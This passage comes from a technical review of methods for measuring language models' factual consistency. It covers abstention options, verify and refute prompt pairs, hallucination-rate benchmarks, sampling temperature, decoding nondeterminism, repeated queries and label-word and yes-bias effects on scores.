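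Mirza and colleagues also tested models without the "unclear" option. They report that models do worse when they have to choose between "true" and "false", and they advise against forcing a choice. But they compared the two prompts on different statements. The three-label score covers the statements on which a model had reached a definite verdict. The two-label score covers only the statements that the same model had marked as unclear or on which its five runs had produced no majority. These are probably harder, so a lower score on them would be unsurprising even if forcing a choice did no harm.

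The F1 measure makes the gap look larger still. Given the numbers of true and false statements, each published F1 score fits only one set of answer counts. The March version of GPT-3.5 had 66 unclear statements, of which 9 were true, and an F1 of 59.26% on them. To get that score, it must have answered "true" to 8 of the 9 true statements and 10 of the 57 false ones, so 55 of its 66 answers (83%) were right. The same calculation works for the other models if they always replied "true" or "false", and they did so in over 99% of cases.

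| Model | F1, forced choice on unclear statements | F1, three labels on the others | Accuracy, forced choice on unclear statements | Accuracy, three labels on the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, March | 59% | 90% | 83% | 86% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 54% | 87% | 68% | 83% |
| GPT-4, March | 78% | 91% | 86% | 90% |
| GPT-4, June | 72% | 91% | 65% | 91% |

For the March version of GPT-3.5, the gap is 31 points in F1 but 3 points in accuracy. F1 was low mainly because so few of the unclear statements were true that even 10 false alarms outnumbered the 8 hits.

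All four models also did better than a coin flip on statements they had marked as unclear. If their other answers had stayed the same, forcing a choice would have raised the number of right answers, and even the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones. The data therefore don't support the claim that forced choices lower accuracy, and are slight evidence against it. A proper test would use both prompts on the same 300 statements and compare all the answers.

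However, Mirza and colleagues did find some link between "unclear" verdicts and a lack of knowledge. These verdicts became more common for statements from after September 2021, which the models could not have seen in training.

### Asking two questions instead of one

An answer of "unclear" can mean that a model has no information about a statement or that it has information on both sides. Allen and colleagues separate these cases with two prompts, one asking whether the model can verify the statement and the other asking whether it can refute it. Each reply ends in a fixed phrase, such as "VERIFIED" or "CANNOT VERIFY", and the two results form a pair $\langle u, v \rangle$, where $u$ is the verification result and $v$ is the refutation result.

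Each half of the pair can be true (t), false (f) or, if the reply was malformed, undefined (e). Only four of the nine possible pairs occurred. The table shows how often the three larger models in the study produced each pair on questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Pair | Can verify | Can refute | Reading | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨t, f⟩ | yes | no | true | 23% |
| ⟨f, t⟩ | no | yes | false | 36% |
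| ⟨t, t⟩ | yes | yes | conflicting | 31% |
| ⟨f, f⟩ | no | no | not enough to decide | 11% |

In one of their examples, the model could neither verify nor refute the statement that the discovery of America took place in 1492, because the answer depends on whom one counts as the discoverer. A single yes-or-no question would have hidden this. Under Calanzone and colleagues' definition, ⟨t, t⟩ and ⟨f, f⟩ would both be undetermined and count as inconsistent.

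Allen and colleagues tested the method on 400 question-and-answer pairs from SimpleQA and 400 from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Half of the answers in each set were right. They used three larger and three smaller models and three styles of prompt, and compared the method with asking a single true-or-false question. They scored the results by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the true statements and the false ones.

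| Test set and models | Macro-F1, one question | Macro-F1, two questions | Coverage, two questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, larger models | 0.633 | 0.699 | 59% |
| GPQA, smaller models | 0.559 | 0.608 | 50% |
| SimpleQA, larger models | 0.657 | 0.736 | 58% |
| SimpleQA, smaller models | 0.570 | 0.624 | 50% |

On average, the second question raised macro-F1 by about 6 points and cut coverage by about 46 points. It also roughly doubled the number of tokens and made each evaluation take 2.5 to 3 times as long.

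As in Global-Liar, the two scores cover different statements. The one-question score covers all 400, while the two-question score covers only those with a definite result, which are probably easier. The gain therefore shows that the method picks out statements on which a model is more reliable, but not that the model is more likely to answer any particular statement correctly.

A rough calculation shows when it is better to ask the second question. If we treat macro-F1 as an approximation of accuracy, the larger models on SimpleQA get about 66 statements in 100 right and 34 wrong with one question. With two questions, they get about 43 right and 15 wrong and leave 42 undecided. Right minus wrong is 32 for one question and 28 for two, so one question does better by that measure. Two questions do better when a wrong answer does more than about 1.2 times as much harm as a right answer does good.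 Allen and colleagues have such uses in mind, and give medical diagnosis as their main example.

Some ⟨t, t⟩ pairs, which have been interpreted as real contradictions in what the model has learned, may instead come from a tendency to go along with whatever a prompt asks for. A model with this tendency would verify a statement when asked to verify it and refute the same statement when asked to refute it. The large differences between model families fit this explanation. On SimpleQA, with a prompt that contained no worked examples, the GPT models produced ⟨t, t⟩ for 59% of the statements and almost never produced ⟨f, f⟩. The Claude models produced ⟨t, t⟩ for about 20% and ⟨f, f⟩ for about 30%. The GPT models seem unlikely to have learned three times as many contradictions as the Claude models from broadly similar text.

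The pairs are still useful for checking a knowledge base. In the medication-safety example, the program combined a language model's judgements with the knowledge base's entries and the statements it inferred from those entries, and found 92 conflicts. One of the inferred statements was that opioids are not addictive. Allen and colleagues use a logic in which a contradiction does not entail every statement, so the program can flag a conflict and continue working with the remaining statements.

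### Facts a model cannot know

Whether "I don't know" is a good answer depends on whether the model could have learned or inferred the correct answer from its training data. In 2024, Zheng and colleagues therefore proposed scoring questions about seen and unseen knowledge separately. Seen knowledge appears in the model's training data, while unseen knowledge neither appears there nor can be inferred from it.

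For seen knowledge, they took 3,000 questions from three existing collections based on Wikipedia. The text dates from 2018 or earlier, and all the models had training data from after that, so Zheng and colleagues infer that the models had seen the facts. A model's score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which they call the net correct rate:

$$\mathrm{NCR} = \frac{N_{\text{correct}} - N_{\text{wrong}}}{N}$$

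Here $N$ is the number of questions. An undetermined answer adds nothing and costs nothing.

The questions on unseen knowledge come from 20 templates, each filled in 150 ways. Five templates are about events that had not yet happened, such as how many gold medals a country won at the 2028 Summer Olympics. The other 15 are about invented people, such as where a person with a randomly generated name was born. No answer can be right, so the score is the share of uninformative replies. "I don't know" therefore gets full marks, although it gets none on seen knowledge.

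The two scores measured different things. Across the 26 models, the correlation between them was 0.27 with no examples in the prompt and 0.34 with four, and neither figure was statistically significant. It rose to 0.62 when two of the four examples had the answer "unsure". Larger models did worse on unseen knowledge. Additional training to follow instructions often helped on unseen knowledge but made models worse on seen knowledge, perhaps because they became more cautious in general.

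Neither score is enough by itself. A model that returns an empty reply to every question gets a perfect score on unseen knowledge but 0 on seen knowledge. The questions about the future also go out of date. One template asks who won bronze medals at the 2024 Paris Olympics, which took place a few months after Zheng and colleagues wrote the questions. A model trained today may have seen the results, so it would lose points for answering correctly.

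These were open questions, which ask for a name, a date or a number. A true-or-false version could ask whether an invented person was born in Lisbon. A knowledge base has no entry for that person, so factual consistency is undefined. The tester would need to add "undetermined" as a third recorded value, and the model would then match the record by declining to answer.

### How often current models guess

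Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, regularly publishes figures on how often models guess when they could abstain. The figures come from a test that Jackson, Keating and colleagues introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The test asks short-answer questions, not yes-or-no questions, on subjects such as law, health, business and software engineering.

The current version dates from October 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, it has 3,000 questions, and models answer each one once, without tools such as web search. Artificial Analysis (2026) explains that it removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, added new ones and corrected ambiguous ones. Most models score lower on the new version as a result, so scores from before and after the change are not comparable.

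The main score is again right answers minus wrong ones, on a scale from −100 to 100. A separate figure, the hallucination rate, measures guessing. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. In the example with 100 facts, Model A's rate is 100%, because it never abstained, and Model B's is 5 out of 35, or 14%.

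Leading models differ widely in how often they guess. The lowest rates on that page are 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI's newest models guess far more often. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both from November. Some earlier models had much higher rates than these. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that, on the old set of questions, the rate was 51% for GPT-6 Astra and 92% for its predecessor.

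Two of the models closely resemble Models A and B. Claude Fable 5.1, from Anthropic, had a main score of 46 and the highest accuracy on the page at the time, 68%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest main score, 54. The remaining numbers in the table were calculated from these figures and the definitions, so they are approximate.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | 59% |
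| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Abstained or partly right | 10% | 37% |
| Right minus wrong | 46 | 54 |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 11% |

Claude Fable 5.1 gave more correct answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it also gave more than four times as many wrong ones. Someone who can check every answer might prefer it, but anyone else would be better off with Gemini 4 Carbon.

These rates would not carry over to true-or-false questions. A guess at a name or a number is almost always wrong, so the number of wrong answers is close to the number of guesses, but a guess between "true" and "false" is right half of the time. Suppose a model knows 40 of 100 facts, guesses on 30 and abstains on 30. On average it gets 55 right and 15 wrong. Its hallucination rate is then 15 out of the 45 questions it did not get right, or 33%, although it guessed on half of the facts it did not know.

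Probabilities offer a way to avoid a strict line between answering and abstaining. Artificial Analysis has a version of the test with fixed answer options, one of which is "I don't know". It is meant for decision models, which are fast models that choose from a list and give a probability for each option. For each question, Artificial Analysis computes

$$50 \times \left(1 + c - (p - c)^2\right)$$

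where $p$ is the probability of the chosen answer, and $c$ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer with a probability of 0.9 scores 99.5, and a wrong one scores 9.5. If the model moves most of its probability to "I don't know" and leaves only 0.1 on its best answer, it scores 59.5 if that answer is right and 49.5 if it is wrong. Doubt therefore protects the model from a very low score but also rules out a high one.

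Frequent abstention can also distort measures of stability, because a model that always abstains is perfectly self-consistent without agreeing with the knowledge base on a single fact. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested decision models on 120 questions, each in several equivalent forms, for example with the options reordered or a yes-or-no question negated. Baseten's Mammoth 27B chose the same option in every form for 99% of the questions, while Clef did so for 67%. Artificial Analysis attributes Mammoth 27B's high score largely to abstention, since the model often chose "I don't know" with high confidence regardless of the question's form.

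## Temperature, sampling and repeated questions

Whether a model agrees with a knowledge base on a fact can depend on how the tester picks an answer from the model's probabilities. For example, a model that gives the matching answer 60% of the time under random sampling can give it every time under greedy decoding.

### Greedy decoding at temperature 1.0

Calanzone and colleagues tested LLaMA-2 with greedy decoding and a temperature of 1.0. The temperature had no effect on the answers, because greedy decoding always picks the most probable token and temperature doesn't change which token that is. They also switched off dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of the network and would have made the probabilities vary from run to run.

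The temperature does change the probabilities themselves. Suppose a model can give only two answers, and the right one has probability $p$ at a temperature of 1. At temperature $\tau$ its probability is

$$p_\tau = \frac{p^{1/\tau}}{p^{1/\tau} + (1-p)^{1/\tau}}$$

The table shows how often the model matches the fact if $p$ is 0.60.

| Temperature | One draw | Majority of five draws | Greedy decoding |
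|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 83% | 100% |
| 1 | 60% | 68% | 100% |
| 2 | 55% | 59% | 100% |

The figure for one draw is the chance that a user sampling at that temperature gets the right answer. Greedy decoding shows only whether the right answer is more probable than the wrong one, so probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 give the same result. A majority vote falls in between and approaches the greedy result as the number of draws grows. If the right answer has a probability of 0.6 at a temperature of 1, the majority of 101 draws is right about 98% of the time.

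Majority voting improves accuracy on a true-or-false question only if the right answer is already more probable than the wrong one. If the right answer has a probability of 0.40, a single sample is right 40% of the time, a majority vote over five samples is right 32% of the time, and greedy decoding is never right.

These differences can reverse a ranking of models. Suppose one model gives the right answer a probability of 0.55 on every fact in a test, and another gives it 0.99 on 90% of the facts and 0.10 on the rest. Under greedy decoding, the first model scores 100% and the second 90%. With one draw per question at a temperature of 1, they score 55% and 90% on average.

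When several label words stand for the same answer, temperature can change which answer is ahead. In the earlier albatross example, the three affirmative tokens together outweigh "No" at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, "No" leads with 52% of the definite answers, because a lower temperature gives more weight to the most probable token.

### Miller's warning about temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero seems like an easy way to remove noise from a test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against it unless the purpose is to study the model at that temperature. He treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set and tries to estimate the model's average score on that larger set. The estimate is uncertain because the test could have contained other questions and because the model could have drawn other answers. For $n$ questions, its variance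 is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{n}$$

where $x$ is the probability of a right answer to a question and $\sigma^2$ is the variance that comes from drawing the answer at random.

In Miller's first true-or-false example, the values of $x$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their variance is 1/12, and randomly sampling answers adds 1/6 on average. Temperature zero removes the sampling randomness, but it also rounds every $x$ to 0 or 1, which keeps the average score at 1/2 and raises $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ from 1/12 to 1/4. Miller describes this as a tripling of the minimum variance.

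However, a single draw at a temperature of 1 also has a variance of 1/4, the sum of 1/12 and 1/6, so greedy decoding is exactly as precise in this example. Only methods that use more information are more precise, such as averaging several draws or reading the probability of the right answer directly. The table applies Miller's formulas to a test of 1,000 facts. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true average.

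| Method | Variance per fact | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1/4 | 1.6 points |
| One draw at temperature 1 | 1/4 | 1.6 points |
| Average of four draws | 1/8 | 1.1 points |
| Average of ten draws | 1/10 | 1.0 points |
| Probability of the right answer | 1/12 | 0.9 points |

Miller also warns against treating repeated answers to one question as independent. A tester who drew ten answers on each of 1,000 facts and treated them as answers on 10,000 separate facts would report a standard error of 0.5 points, half the correct value.

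His second example shows that temperature zero can also shift the average. If the values of $x$ are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the average score at a temperature of 1 is 2/3. Three quarters of the values are above 0.5, so the average score at temperature zero is 3/4. The variance of the question scores rises about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16.

This is a serious problem for anyone who uses a greedy score to predict how often a model will be right when users sample from it. It matters less for factual consistency as Calanzone and colleagues define it, because their definition depends only on which token is most probable, and 3/4 is the correct score by that definition. If a tester cares only about the facts in the test, and not about a larger set they might represent, a repeatable greedy score also has no sampling error.

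*Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* reports that evaluations often treat language models as deterministic and that the use of better statistical methods is uneven.

### Temperature zero is not fully repeatable

Greedy decoding can return different texts for the same prompt, although in theory it should return the same one every time. Horace He and colleagues tested this in 2025 for Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. They gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

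The differences come from rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the total. With three digits, for example, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. A server usually processes several users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. The reply to one user can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

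Thinking Machines Lab argues that the usual calculations in ordinary text generation give identical results when a computer repeats them on exactly the same batch. It therefore rejects the common explanation that outputs vary because parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order. When the researchers replaced the calculations with versions that do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

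Repeatable answers take longer to generate. In a separate test with a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds and the best repeatable version took 42 seconds, about 62% longer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for a later version. That version also lets users fix the random seed for each request to reproduce a sampled answer at temperatures above zero.

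People who use a model through a company's servers usually don't have these options. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) note in *GYROval* that such services do not guarantee repeatable output, and they quote a warning about this from Anthropic's documentation. In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) examined a safety-testing program from Japan's AI Safety Institute that uses a language model to give pass-or-fail verdicts. The program did not set a temperature, so it ran at the provider's default of 1.0, and some verdicts changed between identical runs. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the problem, but the verdicts on one or two of seven borderline items still changed, even when Tamba restricted the model to the most probable token.

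Tamba's seven items were borderline cases, so most verdicts are probably much more stable. For one-word answers, rounding matters only when the two most likely tokens are almost tied, so a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.97 will not switch to "no". Rounding is more likely to change longer answers, because one changed token can affect everything after it.

### Asking the same question several times

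The Global-Liar study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ran every prompt five times. Mirza and colleagues measured stability by mode frequency, the share of runs that gave the most common verdict. If four of the five runs return "true", the mode frequency is 0.8. Even a program that flips a coin between "true" and "false" would average 0.69.

At temperature zero, all the models had a high mode frequency. It was lower for statements from after September 2021, when the models' training data ended, which suggests that instability partly reflects missing knowledge. Mode frequency also fell as the temperature rose, most sharply for the June versions of GPT-3.5.

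Voting over the five runs made almost no difference at temperature zero, as expected when the answers are nearly identical. For every model, the majority vote's F1 score was within about half a point of a single run's, and sometimes below it. Voting generally helped only at temperatures above 1.

The F1 scores in this comparison are 48% to 57%, much lower than the models' accuracy of 67% to 82%. We can reproduce these scores from the published counts of right and wrong verdicts by averaging separate F1 scores for "true", "false" and "unclear". The correct label was never "unclear", so its F1 score is always zero, which lowers the average.

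Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, ran a larger test of repetition by asking openly available models multiple-choice general-knowledge questions ten times each, at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. They counted a model as consistent on a question if at least nine of its ten answers were the same, whether right or wrong. The table shows some of the results.

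| Model | Temperature | Average accuracy | Questions answered consistently | Accuracy on those questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.3 | 65% | 79% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1.0 | 62% | 50% | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.3 | 81% | 98% | 81% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 81% | 94% | 83% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.3 | 70% | 99% | 71% |

Most of the instability did not show up in overall accuracy. At a temperature of 1.0, the smaller Llama model's score typically varied by only about 0.3 points between repetitions, yet the model was consistent on just half of the questions. Lucky and unlucky draws largely cancel out over a whole test, so a stable total is weak evidence that a model will give the same answer to any particular question.

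Consistent answers were not always correct either. Mixtral answered 99% of the questions consistently, but it was wrong on 29% of those. At the higher temperature, the smaller Llama model answered fewer questions consistently, but a larger share of its consistent answers were correct. Answers that stay the same despite more randomness appear to be more reliable, at least in that model.

The rule of nine identical answers out of ten also shows why Calanzone and colleagues considered self-consistency hard to measure. In the example with two answers and a probability of 0.60, the model passes about 5% of the time at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.3 raises the probability of the right answer to 0.79 and the pass rate to about 36%, even though the model's knowledge of the fact is the same.

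Repetition also has diminishing returns. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis by Žatuchin in which increasing the number of runs from one to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. More runs reduce sampling noise but not the effects of which questions were chosen or how they were worded.

### Raising the temperature until an answer fails

In *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025) looked for the temperature at which a correct answer stops being reliable. They tested five models on three sets of open questions. For each model and set, they chose 1,000 questions that the model had answered correctly at temperature zero. They then raised the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 in steps of 0.2 and asked each question ten times at every step. The "breaking temperature" $t_b$ is the first temperature at which fewer than half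 of the ten answers are right.

Their score combines $t_b$ with the entropy $H$ of the model's original answer, which runs from 0 for a certain answer to 1 for complete uncertainty among ten candidate tokens. In its simplest form, the calculation is

$$f = (1-H)(t_b+1) - \frac{H}{t_b+1}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{f+1}{f+2}$$

A fact with an entropy of 0.2 that breaks at a temperature of 1.0 has an $f$ of 1.5 and a score of 0.71. Facts that do not break at any temperature up to 2.0 automatically get a score of 1.

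The average scores were 0.76 for LLaMA-3.2 3B, 0.81 for LLaMA-3.1 8B, 0.86 for Qwen-2.5 3B, 0.92 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.94 for Qwen-2.5 14B. Qwen-2.5 3B scored higher than LLaMA-3.1 8B, which is more than twice its size, so size alone does not determine robustness. The highest averages depend heavily on the automatic score of 1. A fact that breaks at 2.0 can score at most 0.8, so at least two thirds of Qwen-2.5 14B's facts must have survived the whole range, and the test gives all of those facts the same score.

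Numerical answers tended to be the most robust, and names of people the least. Fastowski and colleagues suggest this is because numbers are often shorter, which leaves fewer tokens at which sampling can go wrong. If so, the score partly measures answer length rather than how well the model knows the fact.

The method would not transfer well to binary questions. If "yes" and "no" were the only possible tokens and "yes" were more likely, raising the temperature would bring its probability closer to 0.5 but never below it, so the answer could fail only by chance in the ten draws. In a real model, a high temperature also moves probability to thousands of other tokens. A correct "yes" would then fail mainly because the model stopped giving a readable answer rather than because it switched to "no".

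### Requiring every answer to be right

Leading models still sometimes fail simple tasks, and average scores can hide these failures. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 current models on 544 questions about text and images that people find easy. The questions form families of four, each with an original and three close variants.

The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score. All five gave at least one right answer in every family, so most of their failures were lapses on tasks they could do.

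Part of the fall is arithmetic, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The stricter score is still more useful to someone who needs every answer to be right.

The results do not show how often current models would change their answer about an albatross. Kelly and colleagues kept only original questions that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries, so the test overstates how often models fail on ordinary easy questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The strict score also combines two kinds of stability that *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measures separately. "Sampling stability" is stability across repeated runs of the same prompt, and "perturbation stability" is stability across changes to details that should not matter, such as wording.

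### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, so a definition based on the next token after the question does not fit them. That token might be "Let" or "The" rather than a label word, and a strict tester would count the model as inconsistent on every fact. Forcing an immediate "yes" or "no" avoids this, but it measures something different from what users normally get.

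The natural alternative is to wait for the final answer. Its probability depends on every chain of reasoning $r$ that the model could write after the question $q$:

$$p(z_f = \top) = \sum_r p(r \mid q)\; p(\ell_{\mathsf{true}} \mid q, r)$$

A tester can't add up all possible chains, so they have to sample several. The probability of "yes" after a single chain is not enough. If that chain ends with "so an albatross is a bird", the probability of "yes" will be close to 1, even if most other chains would have led to "no".

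Greedy decoding can also give an unrepresentative answer. Suppose the first token of the reasoning decides which of three chains a model follows. At a temperature of 1, the model follows chain A 40% of the time and chains B and C 30% of the time each. Chain A leads to "yes" 5% of the time, and chains B and C each lead to "yes" 90% of the time, so 56% of the replies are "yes". But greedy decoding follows chain A and answers "no". At a temperature of 0.3, chain A becomes more common, and only 43% of the replies are "yes". Lowering the temperature has changed the majority answer, which cannot happen when a model chooses directly between two tokens.

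Rounding errors also matter more for reasoning models. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that small rounding differences in early tokens can lead these models to different chains of thought and affect their accuracy, even under greedy decoding. Changing the batch size or the number or type of graphics processors can alone cause these differences.

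For answers that require reasoning, Miller recommends asking each question several times and averaging the results. Testers can then report the share of runs that match the recorded truth value, or also take a majority vote if they need a single verdict. Tamba notes that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer accept a temperature setting, so testers cannot set it to zero and have little alternative to repeating the question.

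## How the wording of the question and the reading of the answer affect the result

Replacing only the label words in a prompt can change a model's factual consistency score from 0.41 to 0.03. Calanzone and colleagues got these scores from LLaMA-2 7B on the same facts.

### Four prompts for the same facts

The basic prompt tells the model that it can answer only "true" or "false", asks "Is the fact true?" and then gives the fact. Three other versions use "yes" and "no", "correct" and "incorrect", or "right" and "wrong". A second set of prompts starts with two worked examples, one true (the earth is round) and one false (the sun is cold). The table gives F1 scores on the test facts.

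| Model and prompt | true / false | yes / no | correct / incorrect | right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B, no examples | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, two examples | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B, no examples | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B, two examples | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| LLaMA-2 7B after consistency training, no examples | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

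LLaMA-2 7B scored lowest with the labels "right" and "wrong" when it was given no examples, but highest with the same labels when it was given examples, so no pair of label words is best in general. A model that always answered "true" would score about 0.18 on these facts, so LLaMA-2 7B must have accepted fewer than a fifth of the true statements to score only 0.03.

LLaMA-3.1 8B's F1 score looks much steadier without examples, but its score on one of the rules for logical consistency ranged from 0.15 to 0.72 across the same four prompts. Calanzone and colleagues switched between label formats at random while training the model in the last row, to make it less sensitive to the format.

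The main results are averages over the formats, which affects the comparison between LLaMA-2 70B and LLaMA-2 7B. The 70B model's average, 0.47, matches the mean of the only two formats for which the appendix lists its results. The 7B model's average, 0.27, covers all four formats, including one on which it scored 0.03. On the two formats that both models share, the 7B model averages 0.39, so the 70B model's lead shrinks from 0.20 to 0.08.

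In the appendix, the worked examples in the prompts for "correct" and "right" are puzzlingly labelled "yes" and "no". If the models actually received these prompts, three of the four differ only in whether they call the sentence a "fact", a "statement" or a "claim".

The label words also change the replies themselves. In a separate count, Calanzone and colleagues gave 2,635 true science statements, such as "phase changes do not change mass", to LLaMA-2 7B.

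| Label words | Affirmed | Denied | Invalid reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes / no | 1,188 | 6 | 1,441 |
| true / false | 615 | 1,742 | 278 |

Excluding invalid replies, the model was right 99.5% of the time with "yes" and "no" and 26% of the time with "true" and "false". Every statement in this collection is true, so a program that always replied "yes" would get a perfect score. We therefore can't conclude from these results that the yes-or-no prompt brings out more knowledge.

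### The tendency to answer "yes"

Some models answer "yes" or "true" to most statements, whatever the statements are about. Suppose a model accepts 90% of true statements and 60% of false ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 65%, the average of 90% on true statements and 40% on false ones. If only one statement in ten is true, the same model's accuracy falls to 45% ($0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.4$). The table compares it with a model that tends to answer "no" or "false".

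| | Yes-leaning model | No-leaning model |
|---|---|---|
| True statements accepted | 90% | 40% |
| False statements accepted | 60% | 10% |
| Accuracy, half of the facts true | 65% | 65% |
| Accuracy, one fact in ten true | 45% | 85% |
| F1, half of the facts true | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| F1, one fact in ten true | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The two models lean equally strongly in opposite directions, one towards "yes" and the other towards "no", and they separate true statements from false ones equally well. The no-leaning model gains 20 points of accuracy on the second test only because most of the right answers there are "no". F1 is higher for the yes-leaning model on one test and for the no-leaning model on the other.

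Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, use two numbers that make such a leaning visible:

$$\text{Bias} = \text{Acc(Yes)} - \text{Acc(No)}, \qquad \text{Floor} = \min(\text{Acc(Yes)}, \text{Acc(No)})$$

Acc(Yes) is the accuracy on questions whose right answer is "yes", and Acc(No) is the accuracy on those whose right answer is "no". The yes-leaning model has a bias of 0.5, the no-leaning model has a bias of −0.5, and both have a floor of 0.4. A program that always says "yes" has a bias of 1 and a floor of 0.

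Hasan and colleagues tested 29 models on whether a conclusion follows from sentences containing words such as "probably" and "might", so their results concern inference rather than stored facts. The bias ranged from +0.84 for Qwen3 0.6B, the smallest Qwen model tested, to −0.66 for a small Gemma 4 model. It was +0.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and −0.25 for Claude Opus 4.7.

Hasan and colleagues are too strict in concluding that only the nine models with a floor above 0.5 did better than chance. Both models in the example have a floor below 0.5, yet they clearly tell true statements from false ones to some extent. GPT-5.4-mini had a floor of 0.46 but averaged 63% over the two kinds of question.

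### Pairing each fact with a false counterpart

A tester can pair each fact with a false statement and give credit only if the model accepts the true one and rejects the false one. A program that always says "yes" then scores zero. If a model accepts 90% of true statements and 60% of false ones, and its two answers are independent, it would get 36% of the pairs right and accept both statements in 54%.

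*Euston* (2026) reports a test of this kind with 200 pairs of mathematical statements, each with a deliberate error in one statement. The base model gave both statements the same verdict in 79% of the pairs. In the other 42 pairs, it judged both statements correctly in 17 and both incorrectly in 25. After training to reduce its tendency to accept false statements, the model judged both statements correctly in 69 pairs.

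In *SWORD*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) give the clearest measurements for stored facts. They took 500 triples from Wikidata and made four false versions of each by replacing the subject or the object. They then used a model to turn the true and false triples into sentences in eight languages. The table shows the results for two small models on the Korean sentences. The last two rows are calculated from the first two.

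| | LLaMA-3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| True statements accepted | 88% | 40% |
| False statements rejected | 27% | 90% |
| Average of the two | 58% | 65% |
| Accuracy with one true statement per four false ones | 39% | 80% |

LLaMA-3.1 8B would rank far ahead of Qwen3 on a test with only true statements, but far behind it on the full mix. Averaging each model's rates of accepting true statements and rejecting false ones shows a fairly small difference between them. In English, LLaMA-3.1 8B was much more balanced, accepting 80% of the true statements and rejecting about 72% of the false ones. Qwen3 gave unclear replies to some of the true statements it didn't accept, and Park and colleagues score such replies as wrong.

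The choice of false counterpart also matters. In 59 of 80 comparisons, the models did at least as well on statements with a plausible replacement as on statements with a random one, even though the plausible ones should be harder to reject. Park and colleagues suggest that nonsensical sentences are so unlike the training data that the models respond to them erratically. They also treat statements missing from Wikidata as false (the closed-world assumption), so a few of the "false" statements may be true.

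Newer and larger models can still lean strongly toward one answer. In *Grounding Generative Verification in 3D Content* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was right on 89.0% of true claims about 3D content but only 61.0% of false ones, while Gemini-3.8-Flash was right on 72.6% of true claims and 73.4% of false ones. Gemini had the higher raw accuracy (73.1% against 71.5%), but GPT-6 Astra scored higher (69.4% against 68.4%) on a measure that weights true and false claims equally within each task. These claims test vision, so the figures don't show how either model would do on stored facts.

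### A word, a position or a verdict

A model that often answers "yes" may favour the word "yes", the option printed first, or agreement with the statement. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates these three causes in 1.35 million trials with ten leading models. On its moral dilemmas, the largest apparent biases came almost entirely from the form of the answer, while several of the newest models had a hidden leaning towards one verdict. Asking the models to reason changed the biases but did not remove them.

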